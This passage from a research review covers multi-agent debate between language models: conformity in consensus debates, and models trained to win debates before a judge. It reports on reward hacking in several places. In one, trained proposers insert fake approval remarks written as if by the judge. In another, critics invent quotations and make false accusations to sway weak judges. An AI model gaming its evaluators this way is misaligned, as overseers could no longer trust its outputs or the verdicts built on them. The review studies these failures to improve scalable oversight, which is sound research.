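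Chen and colleagues' procedure keeps disagreements visible, which gives it some protection. But in both experiments, the models were only prompted to cooperate. Training them to cooperate would require a reward, and the one in Chen and colleagues' theory can't be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Rewarding agreement would encourage agreement traps, and rewarding the judge's approval would give the models a reason to go back to persuading.

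## Groups of models that debate until they agree

The main risk in multi-agent debate is conformity, where a model abandons its answer because other models gave a different one, regardless of how good their arguments are.

### The original procedure

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate* (2023). The models, often copies of the same model, give answers with their reasoning and revise both for a fixed number of rounds. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

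Du and colleagues reported gains on arithmetic and other reasoning problems, and many variants followed. But the procedure combines a discussion with a vote, and voting alone can raise accuracy. To measure what the discussion adds, researchers have to compare the final answer with a vote on the models' first answers.

Early studies found that debate beat voting, though part of its lead may have come from errors in extracting the models' answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B solve school mathematics problems. When they extracted the final answers with the method from Du's study, debate scored 75 per cent and voting 67 per cent. When they told the models to write the final answer in a fixed format that a program could find more reliably, debate scored 89 per cent and voting 94 per cent.

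### Correct answers that disappear

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three that mixed stronger and weaker models. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest, followed by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The groups debated for two rounds on common-sense questions, exam questions from many subjects (the MMLU benchmark) and school mathematics. The figures below are the percentages of questions that the majority answered correctly before and after debate.

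| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
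| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten groups and three subjects, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 cases, including every group on common sense. In many groups it kept falling from the first round to the second. Many of the changes are small compared with the standard errors, which range from about one to four points. Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can do harm even when the stronger models are in the majority. The clear case is the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 7 to 8 points in every subject. Groups with two GPTs never lost more than about two points.

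Individual models changed from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. That explains the falling accuracy, but it doesn't show that the models found bad arguments more convincing than good ones. If a group starts with 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and a tenth of each switch at random, it loses eight correct answers and gains at most two.

Models were most likely to drop a correct answer when no other model in the group shared it. This looks like conformity, although a model probably also has low confidence on questions that only it gets right. Social pressure also seemed to build, since models that had kept their correct answers in the first round were more likely to drop them in the second.

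Wynn and colleagues then tested an incentive. In surveys, people's answers to factual questions about politics show less partisan bias when they earn money for being right, so the researchers told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The models dropped correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. However, the models never received a payoff, and describing rewards in a prompt is very different from training, in which rewards change how a model behaves. The prompt also still asked for "an updated answer", which may encourage a model to change its answer.

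### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with others. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried to measure how much it contributes to these failures, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked at debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one model was right:

disagreement collapse rate = (such debates that did not end with every model right) / (all such debates)

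The rate was 55 to 86 per cent for pairs of models and 27 to 52 per cent for groups of three. This measure makes the groups of three look worse than they were, because it counts a debate as a collapse even if two of the three models end up right and the vote is correct.

The negative agreement rate is how often an individual model abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. The sycophancy score, from 0 to 100, is GPT-5-mini's rating of how much the model echoed others without reasoning for itself. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90 in debates on common-sense questions. When a model judge picked the final answer, its sycophancy score had a correlation of 0.64 with the collapse rate.

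The 0.90 is less informative than it looks because GPT-5-mini's scoring instructions were to look for models that changed their responses to match others. A model that often abandons correct answers would probably get a high score anyway.

A second experiment gives better evidence about cause, because Yao and colleagues varied the sycophancy themselves. They wrote prompts for eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who values harmony over accuracy. Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst. When a Qwen model debated a Llama model on common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 79.0 to 82.1 per cent across all combinations of personas. Two troublemakers scored highest, compared with 81.0 per cent for the same models without personas. Making the models less agreeable therefore helped a little, but even the best pair did worse than Qwen alone, which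 scored 85.5 per cent.

### Revising alone

A model may improve its answer just by rereading it. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated this effect from that of discussion. Working in teams of ten, copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the first condition, each copy read the reasoning of the other nine. In the second, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third, it read nine pieces of reasoning about unrelated problems, which tested whether a longer prompt has an effect by itself. Every condition ended with a vote.

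| Task and model | One model, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
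| Exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Revising alone did better than debate in all six rows and used between a third and a half as many tokens, although debate did much better than a single attempt in some rows. The differences between revising and debate for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen's six-point difference on exam questions may not be robust either, since it disappeared when Bertalanič and Fortuna made the models' answers more random.

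They describe three ways in which debate fails:

- **Conformity.** After debate, up to 86 per cent of answers matched the most common answer the other copies had given in the previous round. This figure includes correct answers and models that had held the same answer all along, so it overstates conformity. A better sign is that Qwen's copies agreed with each other more after debating exam questions (90 per cent) than after revising alone (82 per cent), although the team was right less often.
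- **Fragility.** On mathematics, Ministral abandoned 70 per cent of its correct answers after reading the others' reasoning. Deference to a majority doesn't fully explain this. Among the cases where revising alone succeeded and debate failed, most of the ten copies had started with the correct answer 56 per cent of the time. Unrelated reasoning also did harm, so part of the problem seems to be that additional text confuses this model.
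- **Loss in the vote.** In Ministral's mathematics debates, at least one copy had the correct answer at the end in 53 per cent of cases, but the vote was right in only 21 per cent. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the difference the oracle gap.

The third failure also happens without debate. On exam questions, all three models had a larger oracle gap after revising alone than after debate. Debate instead removed correct answers from the group altogether. At least one copy of Qwen was right on 88 per cent of exam questions after revising alone and 74 per cent after debate, though some of the additional correct answers after revising alone must have been lucky guesses among four options.

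Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote partly because Qwen's copies seemed to benefit from debate individually. On exam questions, they corrected 18.9 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned only 12.9 per cent of their correct ones. But the two rates apply to different numbers of answers. If r is the share of wrong answers that get corrected and v the share of correct answers that get lost, accuracy stays the same when

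accuracy = r / (r + v) = 18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9) ≈ 59 per cent

At that level, gains and losses are both about 7.7 points per round. The copies were right 60 per cent of the time after debate, so there was no individual improvement that voting could have lost.

The experiment also shows that a limit on answer length can look like a failure of reasoning. When the researchers first capped answers at 350 tokens, Ministral trailed by 26 points on exam questions after debate. Reading nine other explanations had led it to write longer answers, and 82 per cent of these were cut off before the final choice. With a higher cap, the difference shrank to three points.

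### Why talk may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li compared voting with three forms of debate on seven sets of questions. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the initial answers was right 76.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73.8 per cent for the best form of debate and 72.1 per cent for a single model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4, 69.9 and 62.0 per cent. Qwen's result depends heavily on the two mathematics sets, where debate did much worse than voting. On the other five, the best form of debate matched voting or beat it by up to three points.

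They explain the pattern with a simple model. Each debater has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After reading the round's answers, including its own, it adds one to an answer's weight for every debater that gave it:

belief in the correct answer = weight of the correct answer / total weight

new weight of an answer = old weight + number of debaters that gave it

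Suppose three identical debaters choose between two answers. Each starts with a weight of 2 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 2/3. After one round, the total weight is 6.

| Debaters who answer correctly | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 |

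The expected new belief is

(8 × 5 + 12 × 4 + 6 × 3 + 1 × 2) / (27 × 6) = 108/162 = 2/3

which is exactly where it started. A lucky first round makes the debaters surer of the truth, an unlucky one makes them less sure, and on average the two cancel out. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that the result holds for any number of rounds when the debaters are identical and all read each other's answers.

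A majority vote is more accurate than an individual debater. If the three vote before debating, the majority is right with probability 8/27 + 12/27, or about 74 per cent. If they vote after one round of debate, the same assumptions give about 72 per cent. Each debater is no less accurate after the round, but a vote works best when errors are independent, and debaters who have all moved in the same direction are more likely to make the same mistake.

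The debaters in the proof's model respond only to how many others chose an answer, never to their reasons, so the proof can't show that good reasons are useless. It shows what to expect if language models also respond mostly to those numbers. To check this, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five copies over five rounds and found it nearly flat on most sets of questions. One exception was formal logic, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 49 to 40 per cent. On arithmetic, Qwen's copies averaged 54 per cent in the first recorded round, while a single copy working alone scored 81 per cent. The recorded rounds therefore seem to start after the first exchange, which apparently lowered accuracy a lot.

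### When most of the group is wrong

Real models may give the majority more weight than this neutral process does. In the extreme case, every debater simply adopts the majority's answer. With three independent debaters and two possible answers, the average debater's accuracy then changes as follows:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 67% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| After adopting the majority's answer | 90% | 74% | 50% | 35% | 22% |

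As with jury votes, debating until they agree helps only when each debater is right more than half the time. Overall accuracy can hide the harm to hard questions, which matter most for scalable oversight. If debaters are right 80 per cent of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30 per cent on the hard half, overall accuracy rises from 55 to 56 per cent, while accuracy on the hard questions falls by more than a quarter.

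If models in the minority always defer to the majority, the group's answer is the same as in the first vote, so voting has the same weakness on hard questions. But a supervisor who sees a two-to-one vote knows that one model disagreed, and loses that warning when the third model gives in during a debate.

Choi and colleagues tried two rules that pull debaters towards the majority. Under one, a model keeps its answer if it matches the majority's. Under the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Either rule raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73 to 76 per cent, still slightly below the 77 per cent for voting. The rules helped because they made debate more like the initial vote, which was usually right on these questions.

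A debate could beat the vote if the debaters gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones. Choi and colleagues simulated this by freezing every correct answer as soon as a model gave it, which raised average accuracy to about 83 per cent after five rounds. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answers, but the result shows how much debate could improve if models could recognise good reasons.

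### Where discussion has helped

The strongest positive results come from groups of different models and from models that reason at length before answering. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a team of five Llamas and five Ministrals answered 62 per cent of mathematics problems correctly after debate, compared with 50 per cent when each model revised its answer alone. On exam questions, the same team did worse after debate (48 per cent) than after revising alone (54.5 per cent). Ten copies of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 90 per cent on exam questions after debate, 87 per cent after revising alone and 86 per cent with an immediate vote, but debate gave them no advantage in mathematics. Each of these tests used only 100 questions per task.

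In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the group with one model of each kind gained 5.6 points on exam questions and 3.4 in school mathematics. It was still less accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone, which scored 82.6 and 93.2 per cent. Someone who knows which model is best may get more accurate answers by asking only that model.

Yao and colleagues report larger gains. Two Qwen models and a Llama model scored 73.0 per cent on difficult exam questions after debating, compared with 66.5 per cent for Qwen alone. But the comparison doesn't include a vote without discussion, so the gain may come from having three answers to choose from. Choi and colleagues included such a vote when they gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor and programmer. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2 per cent and voting 82.4 per cent, a difference of five questions out of 272.

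These are mostly small models, and larger ones don't all behave the same way. With Qwen2.5-32B, 95 per cent of answers matched the previous round's most common answer, and debate did worse than having each model revise its answer alone. Ji's panels of GPT-5.5 were about five percentage points more accurate on one dataset when they could read the earlier discussion.

Models can also be trained to debate. Wynn and colleagues point to two studies from 2025, *ACC-Collab* and *Multiagent Finetuning*, which trained some models to propose answers and others to criticise them. In both studies, the trained models did better on reasoning tests than untrained models that debated. This training costs more than prompting, and beating untrained debate is a weak test if untrained debate does worse than a vote.

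Debate also takes more computation than voting. A vote among five models requires five answers. Two rounds of debate bring the total to fifteen, and for ten of those the model must first read the other four models' explanations. A gain of a few points may justify the extra computation on an important question, but a fair comparison would give the vote the same amount of computation, which it could use for more models or more attempts.

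### Debate among evaluators

Some researchers use multi-agent debate to judge other models' answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changed when the answers appeared in the opposite order. It compared a single judge with ChatEval, a system in which copies of the judge take roles such as critic and scientist and discuss the answers.

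With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the share of inconsistent verdicts from 13 to 33 per cent on easy pairs of answers and from 39 to 65 per cent on hard ones. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share rose from 18 to 26 per cent on easy pairs but fell from 65 to 52 per cent on hard ones. That improvement is doubtful, because in the study's main results only 41 per cent of the same model's verdicts on hard pairs were inconsistent when it worked alone. Panels of different judges that voted without debating were slightly more consistent than their best member.

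A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer. But Feng and colleagues also found that, across 13 judges, the less consistent ones made more errors on questions with known correct verdicts.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) directly measured how accurately small models judge whether a solution is correct when they are given the reference answer. In the debates, three judges gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and revised for up to five rounds. In every version, the group ended up less accurate than its strongest member alone, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points in the best cases. The best vote without discussion reached 89.61 per cent, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge.

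Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread more easily than a correction. The reference answer also made the task fairly simple. Voting added almost nothing because the best judges tended to make the same mistakes, and discussion can't easily correct an error they all share.

### What carries over to debates before a judge

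A debater assigned the correct answer has to keep defending it, so it can't conform in the most direct way, by switching to another debater's answer. The falling accuracy in groups that debate until they agree is therefore not evidence that debate before a judge loses correct answers in the same way.

The protection weakens if debaters are allowed to agree with each other, which led to the agreement traps in Disagreement Resolution. A jury whose members confer can also lose a correct minority view.

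Adding a judge can help even when debaters are free to change their minds. When Yao and colleagues had a Qwen judge choose between the answers of two debaters, one Qwen and one Llama, accuracy rose from 65.8 to 72.3 per cent on difficult exam questions and from 81.0 to 86.5 per cent on common-sense questions. Two debaters who disagree have no majority, so a third model that picks one of their answers is useful even if their arguments are bad.

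The payoff prompt's failure is little evidence about debaters trained as the 2018 proposal intended, because those debaters would lose reward for giving in to a false answer. But many experiments with judges rely on instructions alone, and instructions may have as little effect in those experiments as they did here.

Choi and colleagues' model describes debaters who count the answers around them, so it doesn't apply to a judge who hears one debater on each side and learns nothing by counting. If the judge's verdict changes after the debate, something in the speeches must have changed it, although this may be the debaters' style rather than their reasons.

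The comparison with voting also applies to debates with a judge. The usual baselines, consultancy and direct answering, don't show how well the judge would do with the same amount of compute and no debaters. A stricter test would compare the debate with a vote over several answers the judge gives alone, using the same total compute for both.

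## Models trained to win debates

Most of the debates so far were between models that were told to argue but not trained to. The 2018 proposal depends on training, which is a harder test because the algorithm searches for whatever the judge rewards, including arguments the judge rewards by mistake.

Suppose one in a thousand of a model's solutions ends with a forged note of approval, and the judge accepts 95 per cent of these solutions and 60 per cent of the others. With an untrained model, the forgery hardly matters. Even picking the best of 32 versions, as Khan and colleagues did, would come across it only 3 per cent of the time. But if each round of training makes every kind of solution more common in proportion to its reward, then

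odds of a forged note after n rounds = (1/999) × (0.95/0.60)ⁿ

and after 15 rounds about half of the solutions contain one. Real algorithms are more complicated but have the same tendency.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this tendency without a debate. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, rewarding them according to the verdicts of judges that stayed fixed during training. Wang recorded acceptance rates over time for 11 of the 12 pairings of model and judge. The rates rose in all 11, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. One accepted solution gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. With one judge, acceptance rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained about five points, so it could have improved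 more than it did with the judges. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either kind of reward.

### Training on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first published paper to report success with debate training. An attempt at Anthropic in 2023 had found no significant gain. The 2024 study first trained Llama 3 8B on debates by people and GPT-4, then had copies of it debate each other about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches and played out the rest of the debate from each. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts.

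The trained model won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31 per cent before this stage of training. The judge became four percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶), although the training never used the correct answers. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but did not make the judge more accurate.

Averaged over training, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time with debate and 68 per cent with a single consultant. Most of this difference came from reading both sides. The judge was right 75 per cent of the time when it read speeches by two consultants arguing for opposite answers, neither of whom had seen the other's case.

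Training nearly doubled the number of words debaters quoted. Consultants quoted 70 per cent less after training, though the change was barely significant. The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training. Debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, who may have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with. But since the judge couldn't read the story, the extra quotations could account for the whole four-point gain.

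### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage in their 2026 study at Google DeepMind by using mathematics problems that everyone could see. Each game goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a competition-style problem, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique within a word limit.
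3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. If r is the share of verdicts in the proposer's favour, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. With six favourable verdicts out of eight, they get 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared model, using about half of each batch to train it as proposer and half to train it as critic.

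The debating model belongs to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67 per cent of the held-out problems by itself. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

The baseline has no critic, and the proposer learns from the judge's verdicts on its solution alone. A third condition replaces the judge with an answer key, which shows roughly how much the model could learn from reliable rewards. The other two conditions use the key only to measure results.

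### Accuracy that lasts

In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily, which Kenton and colleagues treat as the sign of reward hacking. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent with the answer key. Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap that the judge's errors had caused:

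share of the gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45 per cent

This share is imprecise because the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. The share would be 57 per cent if that figure were one point lower and 37 per cent if it were one point higher. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of 99.87 per cent that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also pools four debate runs with different word limits or prompts and compares them with three baseline runs.

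They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. This seems right, because debate is most useful on tasks without an answer key, where nobody can see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Part of the difference may come from slower learning. To keep the game stable, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A baseline with the lower learning rate would test this, but the study does not report one. But slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Accuracy with debate levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training, and matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both players had largely stopped improving by then.

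### What the players learned

By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the baseline's solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or the absent critic. By 60 per cent of the way through, almost all did. The judge's evaluations also became careless and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions was to a problem about a boss who adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile, in order, over a day. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The proposer reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 might be left, and that letter 9 arrives straight after lunch and is typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The proposer then added comments such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer.

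In fact, the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some of the old letters before it arrives. If k old letters are left, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be already finished, so there are k + 2 possibilities. The correct total is

sum over k of C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 448 + 256 = 704

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from seven. A critic could have pointed out the mistaken assumption in one sentence.

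With a critic present, the proposer didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues print one late debate in which the critic did what it should do in theory. The problem concerns three positive numbers whose product is 1. Their sum and the sum of their reciprocals add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. The proposer showed that the numbers' sum must be at least about 3.62, assumed it could equal 3.62, and gave an answer of about 15.86.

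The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that no three such numbers have that sum. The judge checked this and found that at the boundary all three numbers would have to be equal. Since their product is 1, each would be 1 and the sum would be 3, so the judge rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so nobody would have caught the error by asking whether the answer looked plausible.

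Critics learned to point out steps that really were missing, but many critiques were worse. Some quibbled about the wording of problems, for example whether the numbers had to be real. The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely later. Another prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour, so training on the reward had overridden the instructions.

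The reward could also override instructions to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to deceive the judge with wrong answers, it soon stopped following the instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to change than one prompted to do so.

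### Why the critic needed a word limit

Model judges' preferences about length had already distorted debates between models that weren't trained to debate, and training made the problem worse. In trial runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every game. That also ruins the proposer's training, because it gets almost no reward whether its solution is correct or incorrect.

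Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique ran over. This kept the game balanced. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held up. However, a word limit may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle error.

They conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. This is an important qualification to their positive result. The experimenters had to notice a weakness in the judge and add a rule to protect the judge, whereas in theory competition alone should keep the debaters honest. They could have noticed this weakness without an answer key, since a critic that wins every game is easy to spot. A critic that won a believable share of its games with false objections would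 be much harder to detect.

### One more speech for a weaker judge

In a second set of experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem alone, so it had to rely on the debate.

The weakened judge did worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the proposer could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. In trial runs with the normal judge, adding the reply brought no benefit.

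The speeches got worse. Without a critic, the proposer wrote remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When there was a critic, it mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and it emphasised its claims with bold text and capital letters. Its valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes. When the proposer could reply, it used capitals too and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply.

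This may explain why rebuttals hardly mattered when Elasky and colleagues used models that had not been trained to debate. Their critics could agree with a correct solution and gained nothing from a false objection, so the proposer had few false objections to answer. A critic trained to win makes more of them, and a weak judge needs help to reject them. Rebuttals therefore seem to correct a problem that the training causes.

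### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out whether the critic was unable to do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, by supporting correct solutions and refuting wrong ones, and it improved slowly.

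The critic could therefore recognise many errors, but struggled to learn how to convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may stick too firmly to its first assessment, or that its verdicts may vary too much for the critic to learn from them. Either problem would limit debate, which assumes that a debater who is right can show a weaker judge why.

### Better answers from a worse judge

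Another 2026 experiment with a similar game had a less encouraging result. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both roles on the harder problems of the MATH dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Accuracy rose in every condition. With this judge, accuracy after debate training was between that of the single-player baseline and that of training with an answer key, as the researchers had hoped, but they showed results from only one random seed.

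But in the version with four speeches, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It would even agree with the proposer in its opening critique, then declare the solution wrong in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

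It may seem odd that proposers improved while the judge was rejecting their correct work. The reason is that this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of all attempts at that problem

Suppose half of the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 20 per cent of the correct ones and 4 per cent of the wrong ones. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, the average reward is 0.12. Correct attempts then earn 0.08 more than this on average, and wrong ones 0.08 less. These differences are the same if the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct attempts and 74 per cent of wrong ones. Training can therefore teach a model to solve problems even when individual verdicts are unreliable, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions somewhat more often than wrong ones.

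Whether this counts as success depends on what the training is for. Someone who only wants better solutions can ignore the critiques after training. But when one model plays both roles, it also practises making false accusations, and nobody has measured whether this affects its behaviour elsewhere.

### Selection as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated one in 2026 by selecting from a large set of finished speeches. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. After reading the debate, a smaller Qwen model estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

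The method then calculates what would happen if a player drew n speeches at random from its pool of N and used the one that did best with the judge. If k is a speech's rank, counted from the worst, then

probability of using it = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 equally likely speeches and n = 10, the chance of selecting the best one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without selection. The calculation applies this selection first to the critiques of each solution, favouring those that most lower the judge's confidence, and then to the solutions, scored by how well they survive these critiques.

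Arcadia Alignment tested debate on 28 questions from programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. On the programming questions, selecting solutions that pleased the judge lowered their accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Rebuttals improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs.

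However, selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. A follow-up analysis suggests this is because averaging the judge's score over many critiques already gives a much more reliable estimate of each solution, and choosing the most damaging critiques generally adds little. The experiment also used so few questions that it could have missed a modest effect.

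Arcadia Alignment gives an example in which a better critique did help. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a small network, but it used an incorrect formula. After a weak critique that included several test inputs but revealed no failures, the judge was 59 per cent confident in the program. A stronger critique used a network of two points attached to a centre, and gave the correct answer as 4 and the program's answer as 6. The judge's confidence fell to zero.

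But the correct answer isn't 4 either. From the centre, it takes one move to reach either point and one to return. If T is the average number of moves from then on, there is an even chance of reaching the other point in one move, and an even chance of spending two moves on the old point and being back at the centre:

T = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + T), so T = 3

The total is 5. The critique had found an input on which the program fails, but made an error in showing this. The judge answered with a single word, without reasoning, so it had no opportunity to work through the calculation. Selection here rewarded an argument with a true conclusion and a false step, which any measure of accuracy would count as a success.

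### Why the experiments disagree

Both training experiments produced more accurate proposers than their single-player baselines, at least with the weaker judge in the Qwen experiment. Their results differ on whether debate protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model and its judge were already good at the MATH problems, and think this is why the other researchers limited each piece of writing to 768 tokens, including the private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' models still had a lot of room to improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions.

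The starting level could matter because it limits how much reward the critic can earn by objecting only to real errors. If 95 per cent of solutions are correct, such a critic wins at most 5 per cent of its games against an accurate judge, so it has a lot to gain from false objections. If a third are wrong, it can win up to a third of its games.

Length is a simpler explanation. A limit of 768 tokens allows critiques of several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated the game when its critiques had no length limit. A weak judge can't be the only cause, because false critiques also spread, though more slowly, when the Qwen model judged copies of itself. Having the last word isn't enough to explain the difference either, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. No published experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

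Studies also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than the baseline, so they consider it essential to train both players together. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough. Both could be right, because selection only picks, separately for each question, among speeches an untrained model already writes. A model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others, and a long run gives it time to discover what a fixed critic always misses.

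A related claim by Kenton and colleagues is that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang compared this with the possibility that only the judge's own quality matters, measured by how often it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Better judges were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, and it was slightly worse in absolute terms than the other judge. But almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they trained, and 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. If the judge's quality matters most, a critic should help to the extent that it makes the judge more accurate, whether or not the debaters are more capable than the judge.

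### Prompts that evolve to persuade

In 2025, Reedi and colleagues optimised debaters by changing their prompts, not the model. They wrote 35 short prompts in seven categories, such as rationality ("You use data to help your argument") and deception ("You invent data"). Qwen2.5 models used the prompts to debate hidden stories, with each argument limited to 150 words to reduce the advantage of long speeches. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the lower-rated half of the prompts in nearly every category and had a model write variations on the rest.

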